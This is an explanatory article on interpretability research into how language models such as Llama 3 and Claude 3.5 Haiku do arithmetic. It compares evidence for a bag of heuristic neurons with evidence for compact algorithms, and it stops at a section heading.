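# Evidence that language models compute by many heuristics rather than compact algorithms

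## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network to improve these predictions. Nobody programs in the rules of arithmetic, but after training on enough text, the model can complete "36+59=" with 95 without writing out any working. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the parts of trained networks compute, studies how the model does this. For addition and several other tasks, many researchers have concluded that the model combines a large number of small, overlapping rules. Others have found something much closer to a compact mathematical method.

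There are at least three ways to add 36 and 59. A schoolchild adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1, and then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, which makes 95. This is a compact algorithm, meaning a procedure with a short description that gives the right answer over its whole range of inputs. It needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, even for fifty-digit numbers.

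A stored table of answers would also give the right answer to this sum. A table for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and one for 0 to 999 has a million, but neither contains the answer for a pair outside its range.

The remaining way is to combine partial clues. Suppose a rough estimate favours every answer from 88 to 97, while a separate rule about last digits (6 and 9 make something ending in 5) favours 5, 15, 25 and so on. Each clue leaves at least ten candidates, but only 95 fits both. In this literature, a heuristic is a simple rule like these, which favours some answers when the input fits a pattern but does not settle the answer by itself. A bag of heuristics is an unordered collection of such rules whose small contributions add up to the model's answer.

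The sum comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which lays out much the same three candidates and reports parallel paths in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already concluded from other models that the mechanism is "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". All three methods give 95, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Mistakes provide a little evidence, but getting much further requires knowing what the model computes between the equals sign and the answer.

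### From text to answer in one forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a number, and different models split text differently. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's open models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Llama 3 8B, a smaller related model, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000. In that model, "36+59=" takes four tokens and the answer, 95, takes one, so the model does not have to produce the 9 and the 5 separately. This matters when comparing its method with school arithmetic, which works on digits.

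The model then replaces each token with a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, a typical size for a small modern model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard account of how layers pass information to one another. Each text position has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream only holds the running total of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. What a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

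Each layer has two parts, and the attention part moves information between positions. An attention head gives a weight to each position up to and including the current one, takes a weighted average of the information it reads from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Because a head can't read from later positions, only the "=" in "36+59=" has access to the whole expression, so the model has to assemble the answer there.

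The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, and an MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By that rule of thumb a model of Gaperon's size has roughly half a million. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them that most of the arithmetic research has adopted. Every neuron $i$ has two vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The key detects a pattern: the better the incoming stream vector $x$ lines up with it, the larger the neuron's activation $a_i$. The value is what the neuron then adds to the stream, scaled by that activation. Leaving out a constant term, the output of the whole layer is

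$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,v_i ,\qquad a_i(x)=f(x\cdot k_i),$$

where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. In older models it is usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys detect in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons and looked up the 25 text openings that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every sampled neuron. One neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes", and another to text ending partway through a time range ("between 3 pm and 7"). The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, the token a value vector favoured most matched the actual next token in the example that activated the neuron most strongly only about 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times better than chance, but most values still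 had no obvious meaning as predictions.

The same experiments showed that the neurons work in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases, the token ranked highest by the layer was not ranked highest by any single neuron in it.

That was a small model by present standards. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) returned to the idea with five models, the newest of them Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma 2. In these newer models the activation is a product of two readings of the residual stream, so it can be negative and a neuron can subtract its value as well as add it, but the sum has the same form. The paper compared the models' original neurons with the units of sparse autoencoders, which are substitute networks that re-express a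 model's activations so that only a few units are active at once. The neurons were about as interpretable as the learned units. Researchers call an interpretable pattern of activation a feature, whether it is a direction in the residual stream or a unit of such a substitute network.

After the last layer the model compares the final stream vector at "=" with a vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, a score that the model afterwards turns into a probability. Because the stream is a running total, the score splits into parts as well. Apart from a rescaling step before the comparison,

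$$\mathrm{logit}(95)=u_{95}\cdot\Big(\text{token vector}+\text{attention outputs}+\sum_{\text{neurons}}a_i\,v_i\Big),$$

so each neuron adds $a_i\,(u_{95}\cdot v_i)$ to the score of 95, and a different amount to the scores of 94 and 96.

Every transformer ends in a sum of many contributions because of its architecture. Even one that carried digits exactly as schools teach would end in such a sum, so the sum alone is not evidence for a bag of heuristics. That evidence has to come from what the individual neurons respond to and how they depend on each other.

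A forward pass is one run of the model from the input text to a prediction of the next token. It has a fixed number of layers and cannot go back to repeat a step. To write a longer text, the model appends each new token to its input and runs again, so it can use its earlier output as working. Most of the experiments on arithmetic test a small or older model and require the answer in a single forward pass, which rules out written working. Their results do not automatically apply to the much larger systems of 2026, which may write pages of working before they answer.

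### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, for example the last digit of the sum from the residual stream at "=". If it succeeds, the property can be read from those vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews why researchers keep the classifier simple. A more powerful one can learn the property itself, in which case its success reflects the probe's ability more than what the model represents. Even a simple probe needs a baseline. In a test on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Ye and colleagues got a score of 0.876 from probes on the neurons and 0.837 from probes on a version of the network with random weights. The deeper limitation, which Belinkov stresses, is that a probe shows only a correlation, so the model may carry the information and never use it.

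The logit lens reads an intermediate vector as token scores. A model normally compares its vector with the vocabulary only once, after the last layer. The lens applies the same step to the stream $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a corresponding method for reading what a single layer adds. Researchers also apply the lens to single value vectors to see which answers a neuron promotes. Early layers often produce nonsense readings but may still do useful computation. Lincroft and colleagues warn that information later layers depend on may never appear among the top-ranked tokens, and that a token ranked first at layer 10 may be gone from the top ranks by the last layer.

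Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its value to zero or to its average over many inputs. Using the average removes less, because it keeps the information that all sums share, such as that a number comes next, and removes only what distinguishes one sum from another. Nikankin and colleagues also propose a circuit, the subset of components that carries out a task, and test it by replacing every component outside it with its average. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the correct answer's normalised logit that remains, on a scale where 0 means that every component has its average value and 1 means the intact model.

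Activation patching replaces a value inside the model with the value it takes on another input. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to Paris, and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to Rome. The researcher runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one vector copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Paris, that vector was enough to produce the difference between the answers. Nikankin and colleagues do this with arithmetic. For instance, they run "226−68=" with one component's value taken from "21+17=" and check whether the probability of 158 falls or that of 38 rises. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers map out a circuit by repeating the swap over many components. Where many components overlap in what they do, though, swapping one may change very little even if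 it contributes to the answer.

Patching a neuron also assumes that the quantity of interest is stored in that neuron, and there is no general reason why it should be. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. To address this problem, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The method patches only a learned subspace, meaning some of the directions in a vector rather than the whole vector. Training finds a rotation of the vector; the researcher then swaps a few of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching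 in a transformed basis, with one subspace left over for activity that plays no part in the behaviour.

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network computes "A and B" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It rotates the pair of inputs through 20 degrees to get the values of two neurons, adds the two values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive. For the input (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, and the result is −1.2, so the output is false. For (1, 1), they hold 0.60 and 1.28, and the result is 0.08, so the output is true. If the first neuron stood for A, copying its value from the second run into the first should make the output true. The output stays false, because 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is negative. It does become true if one rotates the first run's pair of neuron values back through 20 degrees, replaces the first coordinate with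 the one from the second run and rotates the pair forward again, because A and B are each spread over both neurons.

A simple causal model, such as "A and B", is a causal abstraction of the network when interventions on the two match in this way. The match is seldom perfect, so researchers report the proportion of swaps on which the model and the network agree.

### Three claims about the same evidence

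The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. Marr's example was a cash register. The computational level covers the problem the register solves, which is to add prices so that the total doesn't depend on the order of the items. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the numbers and what steps it follows to add them, perhaps using decimal digits and adding from the right with a carry. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as gears or transistors. Two registers can solve the same problem with different algorithms and different hardware.

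When a transformer adds numbers, the computational and implementation levels are clear enough. The implementation consists of tensor operations, the matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear functions that the model runs on hardware. The dispute is about the algorithmic level between them. Ku and colleagues list activation patching and sparse autoencoders among the tools for studying implementation. This classification matters because a catalogue of neurons and their effects does not automatically describe an algorithm.

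Discussions of the experiments tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that the model does not use the textbook algorithm. To support it, a researcher needs to show that the algorithm's intermediate quantities, such as a 1 carried from the ones column to the tens column, play no part in the model's answer. The researcher does not need to show what the model does instead.

Someone who claims that the model uses a messier or unfamiliar algorithm must also describe what the model represents and how it gets from there to the answer, and that description has to predict the effects of ablation and patching. A bag of heuristics could qualify as such an algorithm, since adding up the contributions of several hundred rules is a procedure, though not a compact one. A short mathematical method that no school teaches could also qualify. The two would differ a good deal on inputs that were not in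 the training data, because a short general method should keep working where a collection of local rules has gaps.

The strongest claim is that there is no algorithmic level above the tensor operations, so that any shorter account of the model leaves out something that the answer depends on. Failing to find a carried 1 does not establish this, and neither does finding hundreds of rules. Nor can it hold for neural networks in general, at least if matching interventions are the test. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of items were alike in being equal or unequal, and a two-step symbolic program matched it on every swap they tried. (Whether a match of this kind is enough to call something an algorithm is a matter that philosophers dispute.)

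Titles are a poor guide to which claim a paper makes. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* sounds like it makes the strongest claim, but Nikankin and colleagues write that models may not employ "a single, cohesive algorithm" for arithmetic, which means models could still use a messy one.

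## Heuristic neurons for arithmetic in Llama 3 and other models

The main evidence that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who released their experiments in October 2024 and presented them at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. None of the four had special training in arithmetic.

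Each prompt had four tokens: a number from 0 to 300, an operator, another number from 0 to 300, and an equals sign. The answer had to be a single token, which ruled out negative numbers and anything above about 1,000 in the Llama models or 520 in the other two. Division ignored remainders, so the right answer to "45÷4=" was 11. The prompts included no worked examples, and the model had to answer in one forward pass.

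Under these conditions Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. The older models are poor at arithmetic. Pythia-6.9B gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and its 75% on division is due in large part to half of the division prompts having the answer 0. To find the mechanism, the researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly. That makes sense for studying how a model gets arithmetic right, but it leaves a small and perhaps unusual sample for subtraction in Pythia.

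### Narrowing the search to 200 neurons per layer

The search began with activation patching on 100 prompts per operator. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time, using pairs of prompts such as "226−68=" and "21+17=". Write $r$ for the answer to the first prompt (158), $r'$ for the answer to the second (38), and $P$ and $P^*$ for the probabilities before and after the replacement. The component's importance is then

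$$E(r,r')=\frac12\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right)-1 .$$

A component that makes no difference scores 0. If a replacement cut the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raised that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05, the component would score ½(5 + 3) − 1 = 3.

Very few attention heads matter for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. Three of them serve all four operators. One copies the first number to the "=" position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second number. Addition, subtraction and division need six heads in all, while multiplication needs 20. Earlier, the first MLP layer adds information about each number to the vector at that number's position. One of its neurons activates for numbers above 100, another for numbers ending in 8, and another for numbers near 17 or 170. From the middle of the network onwards, the important computation happens in the MLP layers at the "="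 position.

This circuit has an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operators, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. Faithfulness here compares the correct answer's logit with the highest logit of any token, so 0.96 does not mean that 96% of answers were correct. An average below 1 means that on at least some prompts another token had a higher logit than the correct answer. The circuit at this stage includes every MLP layer, so it is not yet a very specific explanation.

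To locate the step that produces the answer, the researchers trained a linear probe for each layer and position in Llama 3 8B to pick the answer out of 1,000 possibilities. Only the probes at "=" succeeded, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The circuit has no important attention heads for addition after that point, so the MLP layers in the second half of the network must be writing the answer into the residual stream.

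The researchers then repeated the patching one neuron at a time in those layers. They kept the 200 most important neurons in each layer, roughly 1.5% of its neurons, and set the others to their average values. Faithfulness stayed high. About 45% of the important neurons for any one operator were unique to it, so the researchers treated each of the four operators as having a separate circuit of 3,200 neurons (200 in each of 16 layers).

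Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, found an even larger effect with fewer neurons. They used the same kind of patching to choose 320 neurons for addition in Llama 3 8B and set them all to zero. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 0.3%, whereas removing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%. This model therefore needs a small group of neurons for addition, whatever we call the method they carry out.

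### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues next recorded each important neuron's activation for every pair of operands and plotted it on a grid with one operand on each axis. Many plots showed patterns a person could name, which the researchers sorted into five types of heuristic.

| Type | When the neuron activates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in a certain interval | Subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
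| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Multiplications involving multiples of 13 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result fits a three-digit template | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the ones place |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | A subtraction neuron that promotes 0 |
| Multi-result (division only) | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Results of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

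The researchers also used the logit lens to see which numbers each neuron's value vector promotes. The ten numbers that one addition neuron in layer 31 promotes most are 250 to 259, and the neuron activates for sums in about that range. They call this a direct heuristic because the neuron promotes the same answers it activates for.

Other neurons respond to a single operand, which isn't enough to determine the answer. One in layer 16 activates when the first number is small, and its value vector promotes 922, 169, 322, 258 and other numbers with no apparent connection. In these indirect heuristics, the value vector often seems to carry information for later layers to use. The logit lens is little help in reading that information, because it converts every vector into scores for output tokens.

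The researchers automated the matching of neurons to heuristics because there were thousands of neurons to sort. For each neuron and heuristic, they list all $k$ prompts that fit the heuristic and the $k$ prompts on which the neuron is most active. The score is the share of prompts common to both lists, and a score of at least 0.6 counts as a match. For a direct heuristic, they first multiply the activation on each prompt by the logit of the correct answer in the value vector, so that a neuron can't match by responding to the right prompts while promoting the wrong answers.

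This test is much easier to pass for some heuristics than for others. 4,216 of the possible subtractions have results from 150 to 180, so a neuron passes for that range if at least 2,530 of its 4,216 strongest prompts have such results, a score of 0.6. A neuron with random activations would score about 0.09. But about half of all subtractions start with an even number, so a random neuron would score about 0.5 on the heuristic "the first operand is even" and would need only a slight bias toward even numbers to pass.

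By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator match at least one heuristic. That figure depends partly on which heuristics are on the list. Remainders alone supply 249 patterns to try (83 remainders, each for the first operand, the second operand or the result), and a neuron needs to match only one pattern to count. Du and colleagues applied the same threshold with a much shorter list, which covered only the ones, tens and hundreds digits of the result, and could label just 66 of their 320 neurons. The two results are compatible because the shorter list leaves out operands and most ranges. The threshold is also a judgement call, because no one knows the true label of any neuron. Nikankin and colleagues estimated false matches and misses by hand and picked 0.6 as a compromise.

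The researchers acknowledge that relying on categories defined by people is a limitation. The neurons that fit no category have patterns with no obvious description, and some may follow rules that nobody has thought of. Labels that fit can also be too broad. One subtraction neuron is classified as detecting results divisible by 8, but the ten numbers it promotes most strongly (192, 384, 288 and so on) are all divisible by 16, a category that wasn't included.

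### How the contributions add up in 226 − 68

The range neuron in the table, neuron 12,439 in layer 24, is one of those that activate on "226−68=". By itself it leaves 31 candidates, the whole numbers from 150 to 180. To see how the model could narrow these to 158, suppose two other neurons are active, one that promotes numbers ending in 8 and one that promotes numbers from 130 to 160. These two are hypothetical, but the researchers found neurons of both types. The first would narrow the candidates to 158, 168 and 178, and the second would leave only 158.

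The model doesn't actually cross candidates off a list, however. Each neuron adds something to the logits of the numbers it promotes, and the highest total wins. If every contribution is 1, the scores are:

| Candidate | Result 150–180 | Ends in 8 | Result 130–160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 171 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
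| 208 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the model converts logits to probabilities, a lead of 1 makes 158 only about 2.7 times as likely as 168. But each additional 1 multiplies that ratio by about 2.7 again. With five neurons of each kind, the lead would be 5, and 158 would be about 148 times as likely as 168. This is how several hundred weak and imprecise neurons can give a confident answer. It also makes the method tolerant of faults, since 158 would still be by far the most likely answer if one of the five "ends in 8" neurons failed to activate.

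This account doesn't fully explain how heuristic neurons get information about the result. A neuron that activates when the result lies between 150 and 180 must have such information before the model gives its answer. Ranges are fairly easy to explain. If the residual stream contains one quantity that grows with the first number and another that grows with the second, a neuron's key can subtract the second from the first and so respond to the approximate size of the difference. The last digit is harder, because a neuron needs a representation in which 158 resembles 168, even though 158 is closer in size to 159. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features, which place numbers on circles, play a part in this, and regard them as one ingredient of a larger mechanism. Their experiments show much more about what the heuristic neurons respond to than about how earlier layers make those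 responses possible.

### Removing and changing heuristics

If the labels describe what the neurons do, removing the neurons with a given label should reduce accuracy most on the arithmetic prompts that fit it. For each heuristic, the researchers set every neuron with that label to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't, all of which it had previously answered correctly. On average, accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by 29 percentage points from 95%. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other prompts.

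So the model still got about two thirds of the affected sums right without the heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons don't activate on every prompt they should, so the model wasn't relying on them for every sum that fit the heuristic. Each sum also draws on several types of heuristic, so the remaining types can partly compensate. The addition algorithm taught in school would probably be more brittle, because if it lost its rule for adding 6 and 9, it would have no other way to get that digit.

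In the second experiment, the researchers identified the heuristics that applied to each prompt, simultaneously removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics, and checked whether the answer changed. For "226−68=", the heuristics would include "the first operand is even" and "the result is between 150 and 180". Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons labeled with heuristics that didn't apply. This happened in both Llama models and in GPT-J and Pythia.

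Part of that gap was to be expected, because neurons for other patterns are probably close to inactive on the prompt, and removing an inactive neuron changes little. The experiment still shows that the labels predict which neurons a particular sum depends on. It doesn't show that the neurons work independently of one another, because a well-organised procedure would also break down without the parts it uses.

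Du and colleagues tried something harder: making the model give a particular wrong answer. They trained a linear classifier to read the digits of the result from the activations of their 320 neurons. The classifier was more than 90% accurate, and they used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To change the last digit of the answer to "120+16=" from 6 to 7, for example, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero, then set the top 50 neurons for 7 to their average values on sums that end in 7.

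In Llama 3 8B, this intervention produced the intended last digit in 81.4% of cases and the intended tens digit in 68.1%, but the intended hundreds digit in only 39.0%, even when 100 neurons were adjusted. Success with the last digit also dropped to 49.4% in Llama 3.2 3B and 42.3% in Llama 3 70B. Control was therefore far from complete, but an intervention that usually produces one chosen error is better evidence about the neurons' function than one that only makes the answer wrong.

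Changing a final 0 to a 1 worked 98.6% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. If each digit had its own independent set of neurons, the distance between digits should not affect the success rate. Du and colleagues suspect a link to the circular component of number representations that other researchers have reported.

### Why some sums go wrong

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 8B's heuristic neurons fail mainly by promoting the correct answer too weakly. They compared 50 arithmetic prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more associated heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the explanation that the model had too few heuristics for them. However, the heuristic neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower on those prompts.

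This evidence is fairly weak because the difference is small and the sample is only 100 prompts. The comparison also measures only the total support for the correct answer, but the model gives a wrong answer when another number has a higher score. In the table above, 158 would lose with a score of 3 if another number had 4.

The steering experiment by Du and colleagues offers some support for the explanation. Llama 3 8B made 388 errors in their test of the ones digit. By adjusting 50 neurons towards the correct digit, they put 213 of them right. The neurons needed for the right answer evidently existed in those cases and had the wrong activations. (This is not a practical way to improve a model's arithmetic, because whoever makes the adjustment has to know the answer already.)

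### How the heuristics develop during training

The final model might not show how the mechanism arose. A network could first learn a different method and later replace it, or keep a second method as a backup. To check, Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had published, from training step 23,000, the earliest at which they considered its arithmetic good enough to study, to the end of training at step 143,000.

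Some of the final model's heuristic neurons already had their eventual labels at step 23,000, and the proportion rose steadily after that. Earlier copies of the model also contained heuristic neurons that later lost their roles, but these contributed less. On average, the neurons that each copy shared with the final model accounted for 79% of the total contribution of its heuristics. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that number representations also develop smoothly during language pretraining.

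To look for a second method, the researchers repeated the prompt-by-prompt removal on every copy. Removing 25 relevant heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. A model with an independent second method should still have got some of these sums right. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues call another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely". That is fair if they mean a separate mechanism that doesn't use the heuristic neurons, but the result can't rule out an organised method that runs through those same neurons.

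There are two more reasons for caution. The first checkpoint studied comes about a sixth of the way through training, so an early method could have appeared and disappeared before then. Pythia-6.9B also ends up getting only 4% of subtractions right, while Llama 3 gets nearly all of them right, so the gradual build-up of heuristics in Pythia may not resemble what happened in Llama 3.

### Numbers as single tokens

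All four models handle each of these numbers as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read and write one digit at a time, as people do with the methods taught in school, might work differently.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that the contrast between whole numbers and digits is less sharp than it looks. They searched Llama 3 8B for neurons whose activations distinguish between digit-level sums, such as 7 + 1 in the ones place, regardless of the other digits. Then they swapped the activations of one such group between two additions without carrying, such as 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If the ones-digit neurons work separately from the rest, moving their activations from the second sum to the first should change the first answer from 578 to 573.

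With the best settings, the swap changed the ones digit alone in 51% of cases, the tens digit alone in 33% and the hundreds digit alone in 68.5%. When the swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer or spread its probability over several alternatives. The rates were lower in Llama 3 70B, from 15% to 33.5%. So even a model that handles whole numbers as single tokens computes answers partly digit by digit.

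This suggests that the heuristic neurons can also be read as responding to individual digits. A neuron for results from 900 to 999 is also a neuron for a 9 in the hundreds place, and a neuron for even results responds to the last digit. Baeumel and colleagues looked at the 20 neurons in each layer that best distinguished sums at each digit position. Many had patterns like those Nikankin and colleagues found, and the patterns tended to suit the position. For example, a neuron for even results was in the ones group, and a neuron for 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues describe this as a small exploratory analysis. If the finding holds more widely, many of the heuristics are organized by digit position, which is more orderly than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies.

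On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to at least one of the digit groups for addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5%. The two teams used different criteria. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons whose activity varies with a digit-level sum, and many of these neurons may have little effect on the answer.

Their results for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, show why the choice of tokens matters. After "347+231=", the model only has to produce the 5 of 578, and can produce the 7 and 8 in later forward passes. Neurons sensitive to the hundreds digits made up 70% to 90% of each layer in the last part of the network. Neurons for the tens digits were numerous in only a few layers, and there were none for the ones digits. Such a model has a different task in each forward pass, so we can't assume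 it contains a bag of heuristics for whole answers.

### The same neurons in word problems and code

People seldom give a language model a bare sum such as "226−68=". They are more likely to describe a situation in words or paste in code, and the heuristics might have been specific to bare sums. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026). They gave Llama 3 8B and two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, the same calculations written as symbols, short word problems and Python code. Every prompt ended where the next token had to be the answer.

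Llama 3 8B gets 97% of multiplications right when they are written in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems. The researchers wanted to know whether accuracy differs because the model uses a separate circuit for each format, or because it uses one circuit that doesn't always receive the input it needs.

For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by patching and compared the rankings. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. For addition in Llama 3 8B, the three formats shared 784 neurons. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic in any format. Keeping them and setting the other late MLP neurons to their averages preserved most of that ability, at least for addition and subtraction. Attention and the earlier layers stayed intact throughout,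 so the shared neurons are sufficient only when the rest of the network supplies their input.

Naganna and colleagues then tried to repair mistakes. They found calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied only the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the failures in symbolic addition and subtraction, whether the successful run used words or code, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. For division, copying from word problems repaired about 90% of failures, but copying from code gave uneven results, which got worse as the researchers copied more neurons. Copying the same number of random neurons repaired almost nothing.

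However, the successful run had already solved the same calculation, so the copied activations already contained the answer. The repair shows that the shared neurons are enough to deliver a correct answer in a new context, but it doesn't show that they computed it or where the failed run first went wrong. For instance, an attention head might have passed on the wrong operand, giving the shared neurons the wrong activations even though the circuit they form was working correctly.

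The neurons' labels support the same conclusion. In Llama 3 8B, nearly four fifths of the heuristic labels on the shared addition neurons concern the result, and a minority concern the operands. Many of these neurons therefore seem to belong to the late stage at which the model turns information about the result into a score for each number. It would be odd for a model to build three separate copies of that stage.

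The labels varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. A neuron can have several labels, and on average only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B had exactly the same set of heuristic families in all three formats, ranging from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the sets for any two formats. All of these figures are well above chance. A neuron's role evidently carries over from one format to another, but the short description that fits it best can change.

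This reuse shows that the model doesn't have an entirely separate set of rules for each way of writing a sum. It also makes the experiments on bare sums more informative about word problems. It doesn't distinguish a bag of heuristics from a compact algorithm, since a program with a single addition routine would also reuse its parts. It also doesn't show that the findings hold for large current models that write out their working. The study of formats covers three small models, whole numbers below 1,000 and answers one token long. In a 2025 talk, *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov, one of the researchers behind the original experiments, described current interpretability methods as focused on simple tasks and small models.

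## Two parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition

The experiments on Llama 3 show little about how earlier layers supply the heuristic neurons with information about the result. Two companion papers from March 2025 trace that earlier part of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method and uses it to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines what the same parts of the model do in other kinds of text.

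Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight model. The model correctly computes all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in a single forward pass.

### Building an attribution graph

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to trace a computation from neuron to neuron. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the real MLP outputs while using few features at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

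To explain one answer, the researchers put the features in place of the MLP layers and work out how much each active feature drives each later one. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes include the input tokens, the active features and the candidate answers. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has a strength equal to the activation of $s$ times a weight that stays fixed for that prompt, and the total input to $t$ is the sum of its arrows:

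$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Feature $t$ becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has a threshold of 1.5, and that "the first number ends in 6" and "the second number ends in 9" each contribute 1 to it. The feature then activates only when both are true.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning typically cuts the nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand and treat each group as one node, so the simple diagrams in the papers depend partly on their judgement.

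The method also takes the attention weights from the original run as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. This matters less for addition if attention mostly brings the two numbers to the "=" position, as it does in Llama 3.

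The substitute is also inexact. Its reconstruction error for Haiku is about 22%, and the researchers add the missing part back as error nodes. These nodes correct the totals for that one prompt, but they have no interpretation and no incoming arrows. Features that stayed inactive because something suppressed them don't appear. Even when the substitute gives the right output, it might use different steps from the model's.

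A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing the features' contributions inside the real model. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published, including this sum, come from that quarter.

### Labelling features with 10,000 sums

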